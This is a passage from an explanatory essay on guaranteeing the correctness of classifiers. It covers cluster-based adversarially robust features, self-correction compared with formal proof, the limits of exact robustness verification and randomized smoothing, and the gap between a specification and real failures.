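The method is more promising if the data vary in only a few directions. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the guarantee then depends on the number of those directions instead of d. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that real pictures of one class vary in about 10 or 20 dimensions. A grid with ten cells along each dimension would still have between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ cells.

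In the easiest case, the data form a few tight clusters. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) considers two clusters in which points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters at least 10ε apart. If an attacker moves every point by up to ε, points in the same cluster are still at most 6ε apart and points in different clusters at least 8ε apart. A classifier that connects points within 6ε of each other, and looks only at which group an input joins, therefore can't be fooled by such changes. It gives one answer per cluster, so two tests are enough to check it. But this helps only if the clusters correspond to the classes the user cares about.

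### Comparison with formal proof

A formal proof that a program is correct covers every input without sampling. Warmbrand suggests looking for an alternative because the proof is nearly always much more complicated than the program, and because it applies to the program as written, not as compiled and run on possibly faulty hardware. Self-correction uses the program as it runs, so the measured error rate includes compiler and hardware errors. It also works for any later program that computes the same function, whereas a proof has to be redone for each new program. However, self-correction is limited to a few kinds of function and leaves a small probability of error.

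Researchers have also developed methods for proving that changes to an input won't alter a neural network's answer. An exact method determines whether any change within a given radius alters the answer. A conservative method either proves that none does or gives no result, and it may give no result even when the network is safe. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods with exact guarantees still scaled poorly to large models. Most work on large image classifiers therefore relies on smoothing, which needs only the classifier's answers.

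Someone also has to specify what to prove. For FFmpeg, "the decoder never writes outside its own memory" is a clear requirement, and an attempt to prove it would have failed on the frame with 65,536 slices. Nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture, so proofs about image classifiers usually show only that small changes to a given picture don't change the classifier's answer.

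A proof covers only what its mathematical description includes. Sun and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, which confirms that their theorems follow from the definitions. But the theorems assume exact Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic, so a predictable random-number generator or a bug in the code that counts votes could still make a guarantee false.

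The British bank's cash machines are an example of a specification that left something out. A valid proof that they always checked the PIN correctly against the card's magnetic strip would not have stopped the man with the card encoder, because he changed only the account number.
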